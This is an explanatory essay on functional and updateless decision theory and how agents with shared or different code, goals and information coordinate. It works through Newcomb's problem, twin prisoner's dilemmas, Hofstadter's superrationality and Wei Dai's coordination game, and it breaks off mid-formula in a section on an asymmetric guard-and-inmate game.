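# Functional decision theory and coordination between agents with the same or different goals

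## Decision theory, game theory and the questions between them

Functional decision theory (FDT) is a theory of rational choice that Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed in *Functional Decision Theory* as a rival to causal and evidential decision theory, the two theories that decision theorists mostly debate. Under FDT, an agent should treat her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function. She should choose the output that leads to the best outcome, taking into account everything that computes the function, which may include a copy of her or a good predictor's model of her.

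Functional decision theory is most striking when several agents reason alike. Two exact copies in separate rooms can coordinate without communicating, because neither can reasonably expect the other to reach a different conclusion. Much less is clear about agents who are only roughly similar, or who share a goal but pursue it differently. At some point as agents become less alike, a theory of how one agent should choose is no longer enough and we need game theory, which studies agents whose results depend on one another's choices, but people disagree about where that point is.

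### Goals, programs and policies

Suppose two mountain rescuers, Ana and Ben, are looking for a lost hiker who is equally likely to be in the north valley or the south valley. They have no radio, and each has time to search only one valley before dark. They are certain to find him if they split up, but have only a 50% chance if they both search the same valley.

Decision theorists express what an agent wants as a utility function, which ranks complete outcomes by giving each a number. Ana's might give 1 to every outcome in which the hiker gets home and 0 to the rest. Ben shares her utility function only if he gives the same numbers to the same outcomes, though the scale and zero point are arbitrary (he could write 10 and 5 where she writes 1 and 0). If each of them wants to be the one who finds the hiker, their goals match word for word, but "I find him" refers to different outcomes for Ana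 and for Ben, so their utility functions differ. A goal that refers to the agent who holds it is self-regarding, and two copies of a program with such a goal have different utility functions.

An agent's source code is the full text of the program that turns what it knows and wants into what it does. Two programs can have different source code and still always return the same output. For example, one program might alphabetize a list of names by swapping neighbours, and another by splitting the list, sorting each half and merging them. A policy specifies what an agent would do for each observation it might make. "Search the north valley if there is smoke above the north ridge, otherwise search the south valley" is a policy, whereas "search the north valley" is only an act.

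### Three readings of "if I did this"

Say Ana thinks it 70 per cent likely that Ben will go north. If she searches the south valley, the chance of saving the hiker is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. If she searches the north valley it is 0.65, so she should go south. She has just maximised expected utility: she weighted the utility of each outcome by its probability and added up. Yudkowsky and Soares give the general rule, which is to choose the act *a* with the highest value of

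$$\mathrm{EU}(a) = \mathcal{U}(o_1)\, P(a \hookrightarrow o_1; x) + \mathcal{U}(o_2)\, P(a \hookrightarrow o_2; x) + \dots$$

Here *x* is what the agent has observed so far, $\mathcal{U}$ is her utility function, and $o_1, o_2, \ldots$ are the possible outcomes. The term $P(a \hookrightarrow o_j; x)$ is the probability that outcome $o_j$ would occur if she did *a* after observing *x*. All three theories share this formula but differ in how they define the hooked arrow, which stands for "if I did this".

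In evidential decision theory (EDT) the arrow is ordinary conditional probability, $P(o_j \mid x, a)$, and the agent picks the act that would be the best news if she learned she had taken it. In causal decision theory (CDT) she supposes that her act and its effects change while the rest of the world stays fixed. In FDT she supposes that the output of her decision function changes, along with everything that depends on that output.

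The theories usually recommend the same act, because the only things correlated with an act are usually its effects. The standard case where they recommend different acts is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time has already put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if, and only if, the predictor expected her to take only that box.

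Using dollars for utility, an EDT agent calculates that taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 and taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000, so she takes one. A CDT agent notes that the money is already there or already absent. Whatever probability *p* she gives to the box being full, taking both boxes is worth *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000, which is $1,000 more than taking one. She takes both, and because the predictor has usually predicted this, she usually leaves with $1,000. An FDT agent takes one box and calculates the same values as the EDT agent, but by different reasoning.

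Yudkowsky and Soares call that route subjunctive dependence. Suppose a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both work out 6288 + 1048. They may differ in design, and neither affects the other, but anyone who sees 7336 on the first can be fairly sure of seeing it on the second, because both compute the same function. The match is not quite certain, since a cosmic ray might strike a circuit. When two physical systems compute the same function, their behaviour "subjunctively depends" on that function. If both calculators happen to be pink, their colours do not depend on each other in this sense, because the one in Tokyo would still be pink had the owner in Paris bought a green one. Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. For example, a scribe who writes down whatever the Paris calculator displays would have written something else had the display been different.

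Newcomb's predictor is like the second calculator because she has an accurate model of the agent's decision function. An FDT agent who imagines the function returning "take both" must therefore also imagine that the predictor foresaw it.

The smoking lesion problem separates FDT from EDT. Suppose a lesion makes people love smoking and also, 99 per cent of the time, gives them cancer. Smoking itself does no harm, and the agent would enjoy it. An EDT agent refrains, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. An FDT agent smokes, as a CDT agent does, because the lesion doesn't compute or model her choice. She therefore assigns the same probability to cancer whether she smokes or not.

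FDT differs from both CDT and EDT in a problem from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver finds an agent dying in the desert and will take her to the city only if she is going to pay him $1,000 on arrival. The driver can detect lies with 99 per cent accuracy but cannot enforce payment. Once in the city, a CDT agent gains nothing by paying. An EDT agent already knows that she is safe, so being $1,000 poorer would only be bad news. Neither can honestly promise to pay, so the driver leaves both behind. An FDT agent pays, because the driver's decision to rescue her depended on what her decision function returns for the input "I have arrived", so she is in effect choosing a policy. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that their preferred version of FDT does compare whole policies instead of single acts, and that this matters in certain problems with several agents, though in none of those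 in their paper.

If a function returns "cooperate" for some input, it does so as a matter of logic, just as 6288 + 1048 is 7336. To compare her options, an FDT agent has to suppose that the function returns something it does not return, which is called a logical counterfactual. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody has a satisfactory account of how to reason from such suppositions, and they name this as FDT's main drawback relative to CDT. They consider having the agent ask instead what would happen if she used a different function. This fails because Newcomb's predictor is modelling the function she really uses, so she would still have to imagine that function behaving differently. They think the difficulty is technical, and point out that people manage well enough when they think about someone predicting them.

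Critics take the problem more seriously. *On Functional Decision Theory* points out that a supposition about what FDT recommends always extends beyond the present choice: if FDT recommended taking both boxes, every FDT agent in history would take both. Assigning probabilities under such a supposition would require rules for working out what else changes. A much ruder blog post that shares the original paper's main title, *Functional Decision Theory*, calls the theory too underspecified to give real recommendations and says no academic decision theorists accept it, though this is an opponent's informal count. The complaint about underspecification is harder to dismiss, since anyone who uses FDT around other agents has to know which of those agents would also choose differently under the supposition.

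### When the other person is choosing too

Nothing so far explains Ana's figure of 70 per cent. Ben is also choosing, and if he thinks about Ana the way she thinks about him, his choice depends on his guess about hers, which depends on her guess about his. The formula from decision theory starts with one agent's beliefs and is used to find the best choice for her alone. Game theorists can't take those beliefs as given, because they are part of what game theorists have to explain. They look instead for combinations of strategies in which each agent's strategy is a best response to the others'.

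The usual test of fit is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing only her own. "Ana north, Ben south" is a Nash equilibrium, and so is the reverse. "Both north" is not, because either rescuer would do better to switch. In a third equilibrium, each rescuer tosses a coin. If Ben tosses a coin, both valleys are equally good for Ana, so she can't gain by choosing one instead of tossing a coin herself, and the same holds for him. Yet together they save the hiker only three times in four. Because a game can have several equilibria, including poor ones, advising Ana to play her part in an equilibrium does not tell her which valley to search.

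The rescuers are playing a common-payoff game, one in which all players have the same utility function, so whatever is best for one is best for all. The prisoner's dilemma is different. Each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so the only Nash equilibrium is mutual betrayal, even though both would be better off if neither betrayed. *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium*, a short post about updateless decision theory (a close relative of FDT), explains that this is not a common-payoff game, even though the rules are the same for both players, because the players assign different utilities to the same outcome. If Ana betrays and Ben does not, for example, she gets her favourite outcome and he gets his least favourite.

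Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT works equally well with one agent or several, and that it gives decision theory and game theory a single account of rationality. This is easy to see with exact copies, because an agent doesn't need to guess the other's choice if both run the same reasoning. This is how they get cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins. But Ben is not Ana's twin, and their definition of subjunctive dependence does not by itself specify how much of his reasoning must match hers.

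### The 2018 exchange

People argued about this in the comments on an essay about a different subject. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, introduced the phrase "realism about rationality" in September 2018, according to the wiki page *Something like realism about rationality*. He meant a mindset in which reasoning is more like momentum, which physicists capture in exact equations, than like evolutionary fitness, which biologists need but cannot write down in simple terms for any given organism. Ngo was sceptical of this mindset, and one of the ideas he associated with it was that there is an ideal decision theory.

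In the comments, FDT became a test case. One sceptical commenter wrote that nobody had yet found a simple decision theory that allows for copies and simulations. In the commenter's view, people had only a simple rule for limiting cases, well defined only for identical copies (give or take some randomness). The commenter had little hope that it could be extended rigorously.

The answer was a guess that the theory could be extended to agents with different source code if they all share a utility function over outcomes. It should be possible to make such agents coordinate, and the theory of how to do so should be simple. If their utility functions differ, on this view, the problem belongs to game theory, where there can be no theory of unilateral decision making, meaning one that determines what one agent should do without also settling what the others do. The boundary of decision theory would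 then depend on whether the agents share goals, and not much on their programs.

The reply raised an awkward case in which you simulate me slightly imperfectly. The simulation then has a slightly different utility function from mine, so the simulation and I fall on the game-theory side of the line. Yet it seems that FDT should be relevant here, since Newcomb's predictor also has a slightly imperfect model of the agent.

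In another thread under the essay, one commenter observed that FDT needs a notion of logical causality, and that nobody has produced one. A sceptic expected logical causality to be as hard to formalise as ordinary causality, and doubted that either has a correct formalisation. Others found that doubt baffling, and cited the mathematical framework for cause and effect that Judea Pearl and others developed.

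For the first commenter in the main exchange, a shared goal makes coordination possible. In the counterexample, coordination depends on the resemblance between two programs, whose goals differ only because one is an imperfect copy of the other. The two sides also consider different decision-makers. "We should be able to make them coordinate" is a claim about what a designer could arrange in advance for a group of agents, whereas a theory of unilateral decision has to help a single agent who is already in the situation and cannot reprogram any of the agents.

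### What can differ between two agents

Arguments like this one are hard to settle with the usual examples, because those examples change several things at once. Exact copies share a program and usually everything they know, so we can't tell from their success which of the two they needed. The imperfect simulation changes both the program and the goal. It is better to change one feature at a time and see when coordination fails.

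Two agents' programs can be identical, nearly identical or unrelated. FDT's definition is about functions, so the two sorting programs from earlier count as computing the same thing despite their different code. The agents' goals can be shared, nearly shared or opposed, and can differ even when their programs are identical, as with copies that each want their own reward. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a decision function as taking in beliefs and goals and returning an action. On that description, two FDT agents with different goals might be running the same function on different inputs, like calculators working on 6288 + 1048 and 6288 + 1049. These calculators' outputs are related but not equal, so the example of two calculators doing the same sum does not cover this case.

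Agents can also have different information. If Ana sees smoke above the north ridge and Ben does not, even a perfect copy of Ana in Ben's place would compute from a different input. Ana and Ben therefore need compatible policies, not just compatible acts.

The last feature is whether one agent can inspect the other, by reading its source code or by predicting it more roughly. This is easy to confuse with having a similar program, since either can make two agents' choices match. *three reasons to cooperate* distinguishes the two. Alice's choice may match Bob's because a similar process produced them both or because they run similar algorithms, even if they have never heard of each other. It may also match because Alice is more likely to cooperate if Bob does, and can tell whether he will. This second kind of match can hold between agents with nothing in common, as long as at least one can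 tell how the other will decide.

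## Identical programs that each want their own reward

The easiest pair of agents for FDT is a pair who run the same program on the same information, and Yudkowsky and Soares open their paper with one. An agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate. Each must either cooperate or defect, and both know that they reason in the same way from the same considerations. If we call the twins Mira and Nora, the payoffs are:

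| | Nora cooperates | Nora defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Mira cooperates** | $1,000,000 each | Mira $0, Nora $1,001,000 |
| **Mira defects** | Mira $1,001,000, Nora $0 | $1,000 each |

Yudkowsky and Soares let dollars stand for utility, so each twin cares only about the money she herself receives.

In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979), the philosopher David Lewis described the same payoffs in a way that makes their structure clearer. Each prisoner can take $1,000, and each also gets $1,000,000 if and only if the other prisoner leaves the thousand alone. Mira therefore controls only whether she takes her own thousand, and Nora's choice determines whether Mira gets the million. This is Newcomb's problem with Nora in the predictor's place. Nora faces the same problem with Mira as the predictor, so Lewis concluded that the prisoner's dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side.

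### How each theory reaches its answer

If Mira follows CDT, she assigns some probability *q* to Nora cooperating. She keeps *q* fixed while comparing her options, because nothing she does in her room can affect Nora. Cooperating is worth *q* × $1,000,000. Defecting is worth *q* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *q*) × $1,000, which simplifies to *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Defecting is worth $1,000 more whatever *q* is, so she defects. Nora reasons identically, and they leave with $1,000 each.

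If Mira follows EDT, she estimates the probability that Nora cooperates separately for each act she could take herself. Learning that she had cooperated would make her almost certain that Nora had too, so she values cooperating at about $1,000,000. By the same reasoning, she values defecting at about $1,000, so she cooperates.

If Mira follows FDT, she asks what her current reasoning should conclude. If it concludes "cooperate", both twins cooperate and she gets $1,000,000. If it concludes "defect", both defect and she gets $1,000, so she cooperates. In the formal version of the theory, her model of the world contains a variable for the output of her decision function. She sets this variable to each value in turn and recalculates whatever depends on it. Both twins' acts depend on it, so she never considers the two outcomes in which they act differently.

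EDT and FDT agree here, but Yudkowsky and Soares think EDT's reasoning is unreliable. In discussing other problems, they point out that an EDT agent who is already certain what she will do cannot calculate the value of doing anything else, because conditional probabilities are undefined when the condition has probability zero. An EDT twin who was certain she would defect would therefore defect, while an FDT twin with the same certainty could still consider what would happen if her function returned "cooperate".

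### One program and two utility functions

The twins' programs match character for character, but their utility functions differ, as in any prisoner's dilemma. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Ben Levinstein and Nate Soares write that the twins "rank the outcomes the same way", with "I defect and she cooperates" at the top and "I cooperate and she defects" at the bottom. But "I" means Mira in one room and Nora in the other, so the outcome Mira ranks highest, in which she defects and Nora cooperates, is the one Nora ranks lowest.

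Copies of a program with a self-regarding goal have different utility functions. Suppose two copies of a program with the goal "gain resources" share an environment. Each copy pushes the world towards states in which it has the resources itself, so the same source code optimises two different utility functions. This happens because the goal really means "maximise the resources that I control", which doesn't assign a number to any state of the world until we know who "I" is, and that differs between the copies. Programs that learn from rewards are an even simpler example, because each copy tries to increase its own reward signal, and the two signals are physically separate.

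The word "me" sets the twins' interests against each other, but it also lets their programs be identical. In FDT's formula, an agent manipulates the output of FDT for a particular model of the world, and that model includes how she values outcomes. When Yudkowsky and Soares formalise the smoking lesion problem, they therefore treat an agent who likes smoking and one who dislikes it as running two different decision functions. If Mira's model read "value Mira's money" and Nora's read "value Nora's money", the twins would be giving FDT different inputs, and nothing in the definition would guarantee matching outputs. Because both models read "value my money", the inputs are the same text and the outputs must match.

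### What the shared program contributes

We can find out which feature is responsible for the cooperation by changing one at a time. Suppose the twins still run the same program, but each now values the total that the two of them receive. That total is $2,000,000 if both cooperate, $1,001,000 if only one does and $2,000 if neither does. Mira now does better by cooperating whatever Nora does. Even a CDT agent would cooperate, without knowing that she had a twin, so there is no dilemma for FDT to solve.

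Suppose Mira again wants her own money, but a stranger with an unrelated program replaces Nora. The output of Mira's function now determines only her own act, so as an FDT agent she defects for the same reason a CDT agent would. So in FDT's best-known success with two agents, the agents have different utility functions and cooperate because they share code.

Mira can work out what to do on her own, even though Nora's utility function differs from hers. So differing utility functions don't always put a problem beyond theories of unilateral decision making. A proposal in the 2018 exchange said that they do, but it was about agents with different source code, so the twins don't refute it.

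The symmetric payoffs also help the twins cooperate. Once we rule out the outcomes in which they act differently, either both get $1,000,000 or both get $1,000, and both prefer the first. Their utility functions conflict only over outcomes they cannot reach, so they have nothing to bargain over. This would change if the twins had unequal roles and mutual cooperation paid one of them less than mutual defection did. Choosing at random wouldn't improve on cooperation. If each twin independently cooperated with probability *p*, each would expect $1,000 + *p* × $999,000, which is highest when *p* is 1.

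### Hofstadter's superrationality

The argument for cooperating with someone who reasons as you do is much older than FDT. *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter, 1985) reprints a 1983 column in which Hofstadter tested it on twenty friends. Each friend chose once whether to cooperate or defect, and Hofstadter applied that choice in a prisoner's dilemma against each of the other nineteen. Two cooperators got $3 each, two defectors got $1 each, and a lone defector got $5 while the other player got nothing. Each friend would get $57 if all cooperated and $19 if all defected. Hofstadter told them to maximise their own money and ignore the group's total, so they had the same kind of self-interested goal as the twins.

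Hofstadter reasoned that if logic determines an answer, it determines the same answer for everyone, just as two schoolchildren who have never met will both find that 507 divided by 13 is 39. Rational players in a symmetric situation will therefore all cooperate or all defect. Each gets $57 if all cooperate and $19 if all defect, so each cooperates. He called players superrational if they are rational, rely on one another to be rational, rely on one another to rely on this, and so on.

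Fourteen of the friends defected and six cooperated, so each defector got $43 and each cooperator got $15. One of the defectors, Scott Buresh, came close to Hofstadter's argument. He assumed that the others were thinking much as he was. He felt like cooperating about a third of the time, so he estimated that six or seven people would cooperate. He then calculated that defecting would pay him more. He had used his own thinking to predict everyone else's, but his prediction left out this last calculation.

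The result doesn't refute Hofstadter, because his conclusion was about players who are all superrational, and most of his friends were not. But it does show the risk of assuming that others are superrational. Any of the six cooperators could have had $39 instead of $15 by defecting, if nobody else had changed their choice. The argument also has a gap. A causal decision theorist can agree that the same answer is rational for everybody but think that answer is "defect". Symmetry shows only that the players will choose alike. To conclude that she should cooperate, each player must also compare universal cooperation with universal defection as though her own reasoning settled which one occurs, and a causal decision theorist rejects that comparison.

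Superrational players can also handle some problems in which they would all lose by acting alike. In Hofstadter's "Platonia dilemma", twenty people may each claim a billion dollars by telegram, but nobody gets anything unless exactly one person sends a claim. If they all reason alike and use no randomness, they all claim or all stay silent, and nobody gets the money. Hofstadter's solution is for each person to roll a twenty-sided die and claim only if it lands on one particular number. Exactly one claim then arrives a little more than a third of the time.

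According to Demski, a researcher who has written on the history of the idea, Hofstadter never published a full theory of superrationality. He coined the word to avoid arguing with economists and game theorists about what "rational" means. Yudkowsky had the same intuition but chose to argue with them about the definition.

### One theory for decisions and games

Yudkowsky and Soares use the twins to support their claim that FDT unifies decision theory and game theory. In another of their examples, ten agents can each pay $1,000 to vote, and each receives $1,000,000 only if all ten vote. If they all know that everyone follows CDT, nobody votes unless they already expect the other nine to. FDT agents each recognise that the others will reason as they do, so all ten vote.

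In the voting game, "everyone votes" is a Nash equilibrium, since anyone who stayed at home would lose $999,000, but so is "nobody votes". FDT agents choose the better of the two, which standard game theory does not single out by itself. In the twin dilemma, by contrast, mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium. FDT agents cooperate there because they reject the equilibrium test's assumption that one twin's act could change while the other's stayed the same.

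Soares defends this in *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent*, an exchange with an anonymous correspondent published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he and Yudkowsky wrote their paper. Game theorists commonly assume that all players are rational, that all know this, that all know that they know it, and so on. Soares argues that "rational" here more or less means "follows CDT", and that if it were instead common knowledge that everyone follows FDT, two players in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma would cooperate. He adds that even the phrase "best response" depends on a view about what would happen if a player acted differently, which is the point in dispute.

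He is right that the verdict depends on that assumption. But two agents can both follow FDT without being twins. They may have different models of the world and so give the theory different inputs. *Cheating Death in Damascus* acknowledges that a full version of FDT needs an account of when two algorithms are similar, and leaves this for future work. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma* argues that the standard version does not reliably produce cooperation between realistic agents whose algorithms are merely similar. The unification is convincing for exact copies in symmetric positions, but the twin dilemma gives little reason to extend it to everyone who accepts the theory.

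### The case for defecting

Lewis thought it rational to defect "no matter how much alike the two partners may be", even if they are certain to decide alike. Mira's choice has no effect on whether Nora takes her thousand or leaves it, and whatever Nora does, Mira gets $1,000 more by defecting than by cooperating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes cooperation with a twin as "auspicious but not efficacious", meaning that it is a good sign that the other twin will cooperate but doesn't cause her to.

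The obvious reply is that FDT twins leave with $1,000,000 each and CDT twins with $1,000. A causal theorist can answer that this compares people in different situations, since one group had cooperative partners and the other did not. With either kind of partner, defecting pays more. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz says FDT's verdict comes from judging a pattern of behaviour by how good it is for the agent. Lewis judged a single act in a situation the agent can't affect.

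Yudkowsky and Soares object that the argument from "whatever Nora does" assumes CDT. They think that holding Nora's act fixed while changing Mira's is like imagining that a working calculator displays 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336. On their view, each theory has its own notion of one act being better in every case, so appealing to that principle can't decide between theories. The objection is fair, but it doesn't show that FDT's supposition is the right one. FDT's logical counterfactuals are impossible suppositions too. Soares accepts this in the exchange, and says that any deterministic agent has to imagine impossibilities to compare her options. The two sides disagree about which impossibilities she should imagine.

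### Leaving the twins out

Another possible view is that the twin dilemma lies outside the proper subject of either theory. Soares's correspondent comes closest to this, saying that standard game theory does not consider such settings, that CDT is only one possible response to them, and that FDT may be best understood as a way of stating such problems precisely. The correspondent expects game theorists to get the right answer with their usual methods once the problems are stated precisely.

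The correspondent also suspects that many problems with perfect predictors contradict themselves, because game theorists assume that players have correct expectations. But two CDT twins each correctly expect the other to defect. A better reason for leaving the dilemma out is that a standard description of a game lists only the players, their strategies and their payoffs, not whether two players run the same program. If we add that fact by allowing only "both cooperate" and "both defect", the two-player game becomes a choice between $1,000,000 and $1,000, which any theory gets right. Soares rejects this interpretation because game theorists firmly recommend defecting in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, while FDT agents would cooperate.

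Lewis disagreed with people who dismissed Newcomb's problem as too strange to learn from. He wrote that prisoner's dilemmas are "deplorably common in real life", and he calculated that decision theories can disagree even when the partners are only slightly more likely than chance to choose alike. His everyday examples involve people who resemble each other imperfectly, so they don't show that anyone will meet an exact twin. Yudkowsky and Soares answer more directly that computer programs are much easier to copy than human brains.

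## Identical programs given different information or roles

Mira and Nora had the same program and the same information, so they could only act alike, which was what they needed to do. In other cases, two copies need to act differently or are in unequal positions. Their shared program then helps them only if it makes good use of whatever distinguishes them.

### Wei Dai's coordination game

Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009, found a fault in it using a simple game. An experimenter copies an agent, tells one copy that its number is 1 and the other that its number is 2, and asks each to choose option A or option B without communicating. Each copy gets $10 if they choose different options and nothing if they choose the same one.

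The copies win or lose together, so they have no conflict of interest. We can therefore measure an outcome by the total they receive, $20 or $0, and treat this as a common-payoff game. It is much like the rescuers' problem with the two valleys, except that Ana and Ben were different people and the copies run the same code.

A UDT agent, like an FDT agent, asks what would follow if its decision function returned a particular output. It doesn't revise its probabilities when it observes something. The observation only tells it which of the function's outputs it is now producing. In the original version, UDT 1, an agent that receives the input *X* considers each possible output *Y* and returns the one with the highest expected utility. McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, writes this as

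$$\mathrm{EU}_X(Y) = \sum_{E} M(X, Y, E)\, U(E)$$

Here *E* is a history, meaning a full record of how the programs the agent cares about might run, and *U*(*E*) is its utility. *M* is the probability that *E* would be the true history if the algorithm returned *Y* on receiving *X*. Dai called *M* the agent's "mathematical intuition". It serves the same purpose as logical counterfactuals in FDT. Dai did not explain how to compute it.

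Let *S* be the function that both copies compute, so that copy 1 chooses *S*(1) and copy 2 chooses *S*(2). To evaluate option A, copy 1 must work out what *S*(1) = A implies about *S*(2). Dai tried both answers. If it implies that *S*(2) = A, then by symmetry *S*(1) = B implies that *S*(2) = B, and copy 1 expects to get nothing whatever it does. That can't be right, because the copies can win the game.

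Suppose instead that *S*(1) = A implies *S*(2) = B. By symmetry, *S*(1) = B implies *S*(2) = A. Both options then appear to win the full $20, so copy 1 may as well take A, perhaps because A comes first in the alphabet. But copy 2 reasons the same way and also takes A, so they get nothing.

Uncertainty about the other copy's choice doesn't break the tie either. If copy 1 thinks copy 2 is equally likely to choose A or B whatever copy 1 does, both options are worth $10. The options tie whenever *M* treats A and B alike, and any tie-break that ignores the copies' numbers makes both copies choose the same option.

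Some readers thought it was obvious that copy 1 should choose A and copy 2 should choose B. That answer wins the game, but it is a policy, and a UDT 1 agent compares only acts. Dai replied that he wanted an algorithm that would solve this problem along with every other problem it might face, not an account of how a person would solve this one. He was asking whether reasoning about logical correlation between the copies was enough.

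### Choosing a policy instead of an act

Dai's repair, UDT 1.1, has the agent put its input aside at first. It lists every policy *f* it could be following and gives each one the value

$$\mathrm{EU}(f) = \sum_{E} M(f, E)\, U(E)$$

Only after finding the best policy does it look at its own input and return whatever the policy prescribes. Dai's game has four policies:

| Policy | Copy 1 chooses | Copy 2 chooses | Total received |
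|---|---|---|---|
| *f*₁ | A | A | $0 |
| *f*₂ | B | B | $0 |
| *f*₃ | A | B | $20 |
| *f*₄ | B | A | $20 |

Both copies follow whichever policy the comparison selects, so each policy leads to exactly one history. For *f*₃, *M* assigns probability 1 to the history in which copy 1 chooses A and copy 2 chooses B, and 0 to the other three histories, so the sum is 1 × $20 = $20.

The agent still has to break a tie between *f*₃ and *f*₄, but this tie is harmless because both copies use the same code to choose between the same two policies. A rule such as "take the first on the list" leads both to choose *f*₃, so copy 1 returns A and copy 2 returns B. Under UDT 1, each copy broke a tie between acts, and they lost the money because they broke it the same way.

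The tie-break must be deterministic. If each copy tossed its own coin to choose between *f*₃ and *f*₄, they would choose different policies half the time. Copy 1 might follow *f*₃ and choose A while copy 2 followed *f*₄ and also chose A. The copies also need the same list of policies in the same order, and a shared goal alone does not guarantee this as shared code does.

McAllister points out that the calculation of the best policy doesn't depend on any input, so an agent that remembers the result has no more expected utilities to work out. The repair works because the copies choose their policy before they use their numbers, when they still run the same program on the same information, as Mira and Nora do.

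Dai's repair made him doubt his earlier hope that agents who each pursued their own goals, while allowing for the logical correlations between them, would reach a good and fair outcome. If those correlations were not enough for two copies that wanted the same thing, he saw little reason to expect them to be enough for agents with different code and preferences. He suggested first specifying a fair way to merge the agents' preferences, then working out how to get the agents to join.

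### Did UDT 1 need the repair?

McAllister's statement of UDT 1 doesn't specify where *M* comes from. In an exchange with Dai and Vladimir Nesov, he argued that a UDT 1 agent with the right *M* would win the game without any fix to UDT 1. Suppose copy 1 is certain that copy 2 will choose B whatever copy 1 does, and copy 2 is certain that copy 1 will choose A. Copy 1 then values A at $20 and B at $0, so it chooses A. Copy 2 similarly chooses B, so both copies' beliefs turn out to be true.

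Nesov called this cheating. If you can choose *M* freely, you can make an agent do anything, including the worst thing available, so we learn nothing from the existence of an *M* that wins. McAllister then looked for conditions on *M* that don't mention which outcome is desirable. He proposed that *M* should predict with certainty which history follows from each output, and that the agent should actually get the utility it expects. *M* should also correctly predict what would happen if someone changed one copy's output and left the other's alone. He checked every case and found that only two versions of *M* meet all three conditions, and both win. In one, copy 1 chooses A and copy 2 chooses B, and in the other they do the reverse.

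This didn't satisfy Nesov, who thought of *M* as a general method for estimating what follows from an output, not something a designer selects for a particular game. He argued that if nobody can say which of the two winning histories will happen, *M* shouldn't treat either as certain. It might give one a slightly higher probability, which could be enough to settle the choice. McAllister thought a designer could choose between the two versions by any fixed rule, such as alphabetical order. Dai asked whether any of this would apply to players with different preferences, and suspected that the discussion was moot if it didn't. He offered a test case in which two otherwise identical agents get 4 and 5, or 5 and 4, if they choose differently, and nothing if they choose the same.

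Nesov's argument was stronger. McAllister's three conditions require each copy to predict the other's choice correctly and respond to it as well as possible, which is a Nash equilibrium. In Dai's game, both equilibria in which neither copy randomises give the best possible result, but this isn't true of games in general. Suppose each numbered copy has two buttons. If both press the first they get $100 each, if both press the second they get $200 each, and otherwise they get nothing. Two copies that are each certain the other will press the first button meet all three conditions and get $100 each. A UDT 1.1 agent compares whole policies, so it finds the one worth $200 each. McAllister doubted that his conditions would be enough in other games. A designer who uses a fixed rule to pick one *M* for both copies has also, in effect, chosen a policy for them.

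Nesov was not entirely happy with UDT 1.1 either. He agreed that the agent, before it observes anything, controls both copies it will become, but he couldn't see how a copy that had already observed "1" could control a copy that had observed "2". Since two agents with no common past could face the same coordination problem, he expected a solution that started from the copy's own position, though he didn't have one.

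### Copies with nothing to tell them apart

UDT 1.1 wins Dai's game because the copies receive different numbers. If the experimenter doesn't number them, they have the same input as well as the same code, so the only policies are "choose A" and "choose B", and both lose. Better reasoning can't fix this, because a deterministic program always returns the same output for the same input.

Letting the copies talk doesn't help if they are perfectly alike. Each knows it will receive the same message it sends, so it learns nothing that distinguishes it from the other.

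Independent randomness does help. If each copy chooses A with probability *p*, they choose differently with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at one half, when both toss fair coins. If they can talk as well, they can do much better by using a procedure from distributed computing, the study of how separate machines running the same program work together. The procedure is a simple form of leader election:

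1. Each copy tosses a coin *n* times and writes the results as an *n*-digit binary number.
2. The copies exchange numbers.
3. If the numbers differ, the copy with the smaller number chooses A and the other chooses B.
4. If the numbers match, each copy tosses one more coin and follows it.

The numbers match with probability 1/2ⁿ, so the copies succeed with probability at least 1 − 1/2ⁿ. With ten tosses each, they draw the same number about once in a thousand games, and they still succeed in half of those games because of the final toss. The coins must be independent, because two copies of a program that generates "random" digits from the same starting value will produce the same digits and be no better off.

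Distributed computing treats getting machines to agree and getting them to act differently, known as symmetry breaking, as fundamentally different problems. Exact copies agree trivially, but they can't act differently unless something distinguishes them. The twin prisoner's dilemma is an agreement problem, which is partly why it makes FDT look so powerful, while Dai's game requires symmetry breaking.

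Any difference in the copies' situations can replace the coins. If three machines stand in a line, they can agree in advance that the one with two neighbours will be the leader. In Hofstadter's Platonia dilemma, the twenty people had to rely on dice, which usually failed. If someone had numbered them from 1 to 20, the policy "claim only if you are number 1" would have worked every time. The other nineteen would have had no reason to object to the policy on the day, since a second claim would only have cancelled the first. A policy is harder to defend when following it leaves someone worse off.

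### The guard and the inmate

*FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* describes a prisoner's dilemma in which the copies have unequal roles. An experimenter clones a deterministic agent, makes one clone the guard and the other the inmate at random, and tells each her own role. They cannot communicate. The payoffs are:

| | Guard cooperates | Guard defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Inmate cooperates** | Inmate 3, guard 4 | Inmate −5, guard 6 |
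| **Inmate defects** | Inmate 5, guard −4 | Inmate −1, guard 0 |

Suppose Mira turns out to be the guard and Nora the inmate, and that each cares only about her own payoff. They might be expected to cooperate as they did before. But the formula that Yudkowsky and Soares give for FDT in their 2017 paper leads both of them to defect. The formula is

$$\mathrm{FDT}(P, G, x) = \operatorname*{argmax}_{a}\ \mathbb{E}\left(V \mid \mathrm{do}\left(\mathrm{FDT}(\underline{P}, \underline{G}, \underline{x}) = a\right)\right)$$

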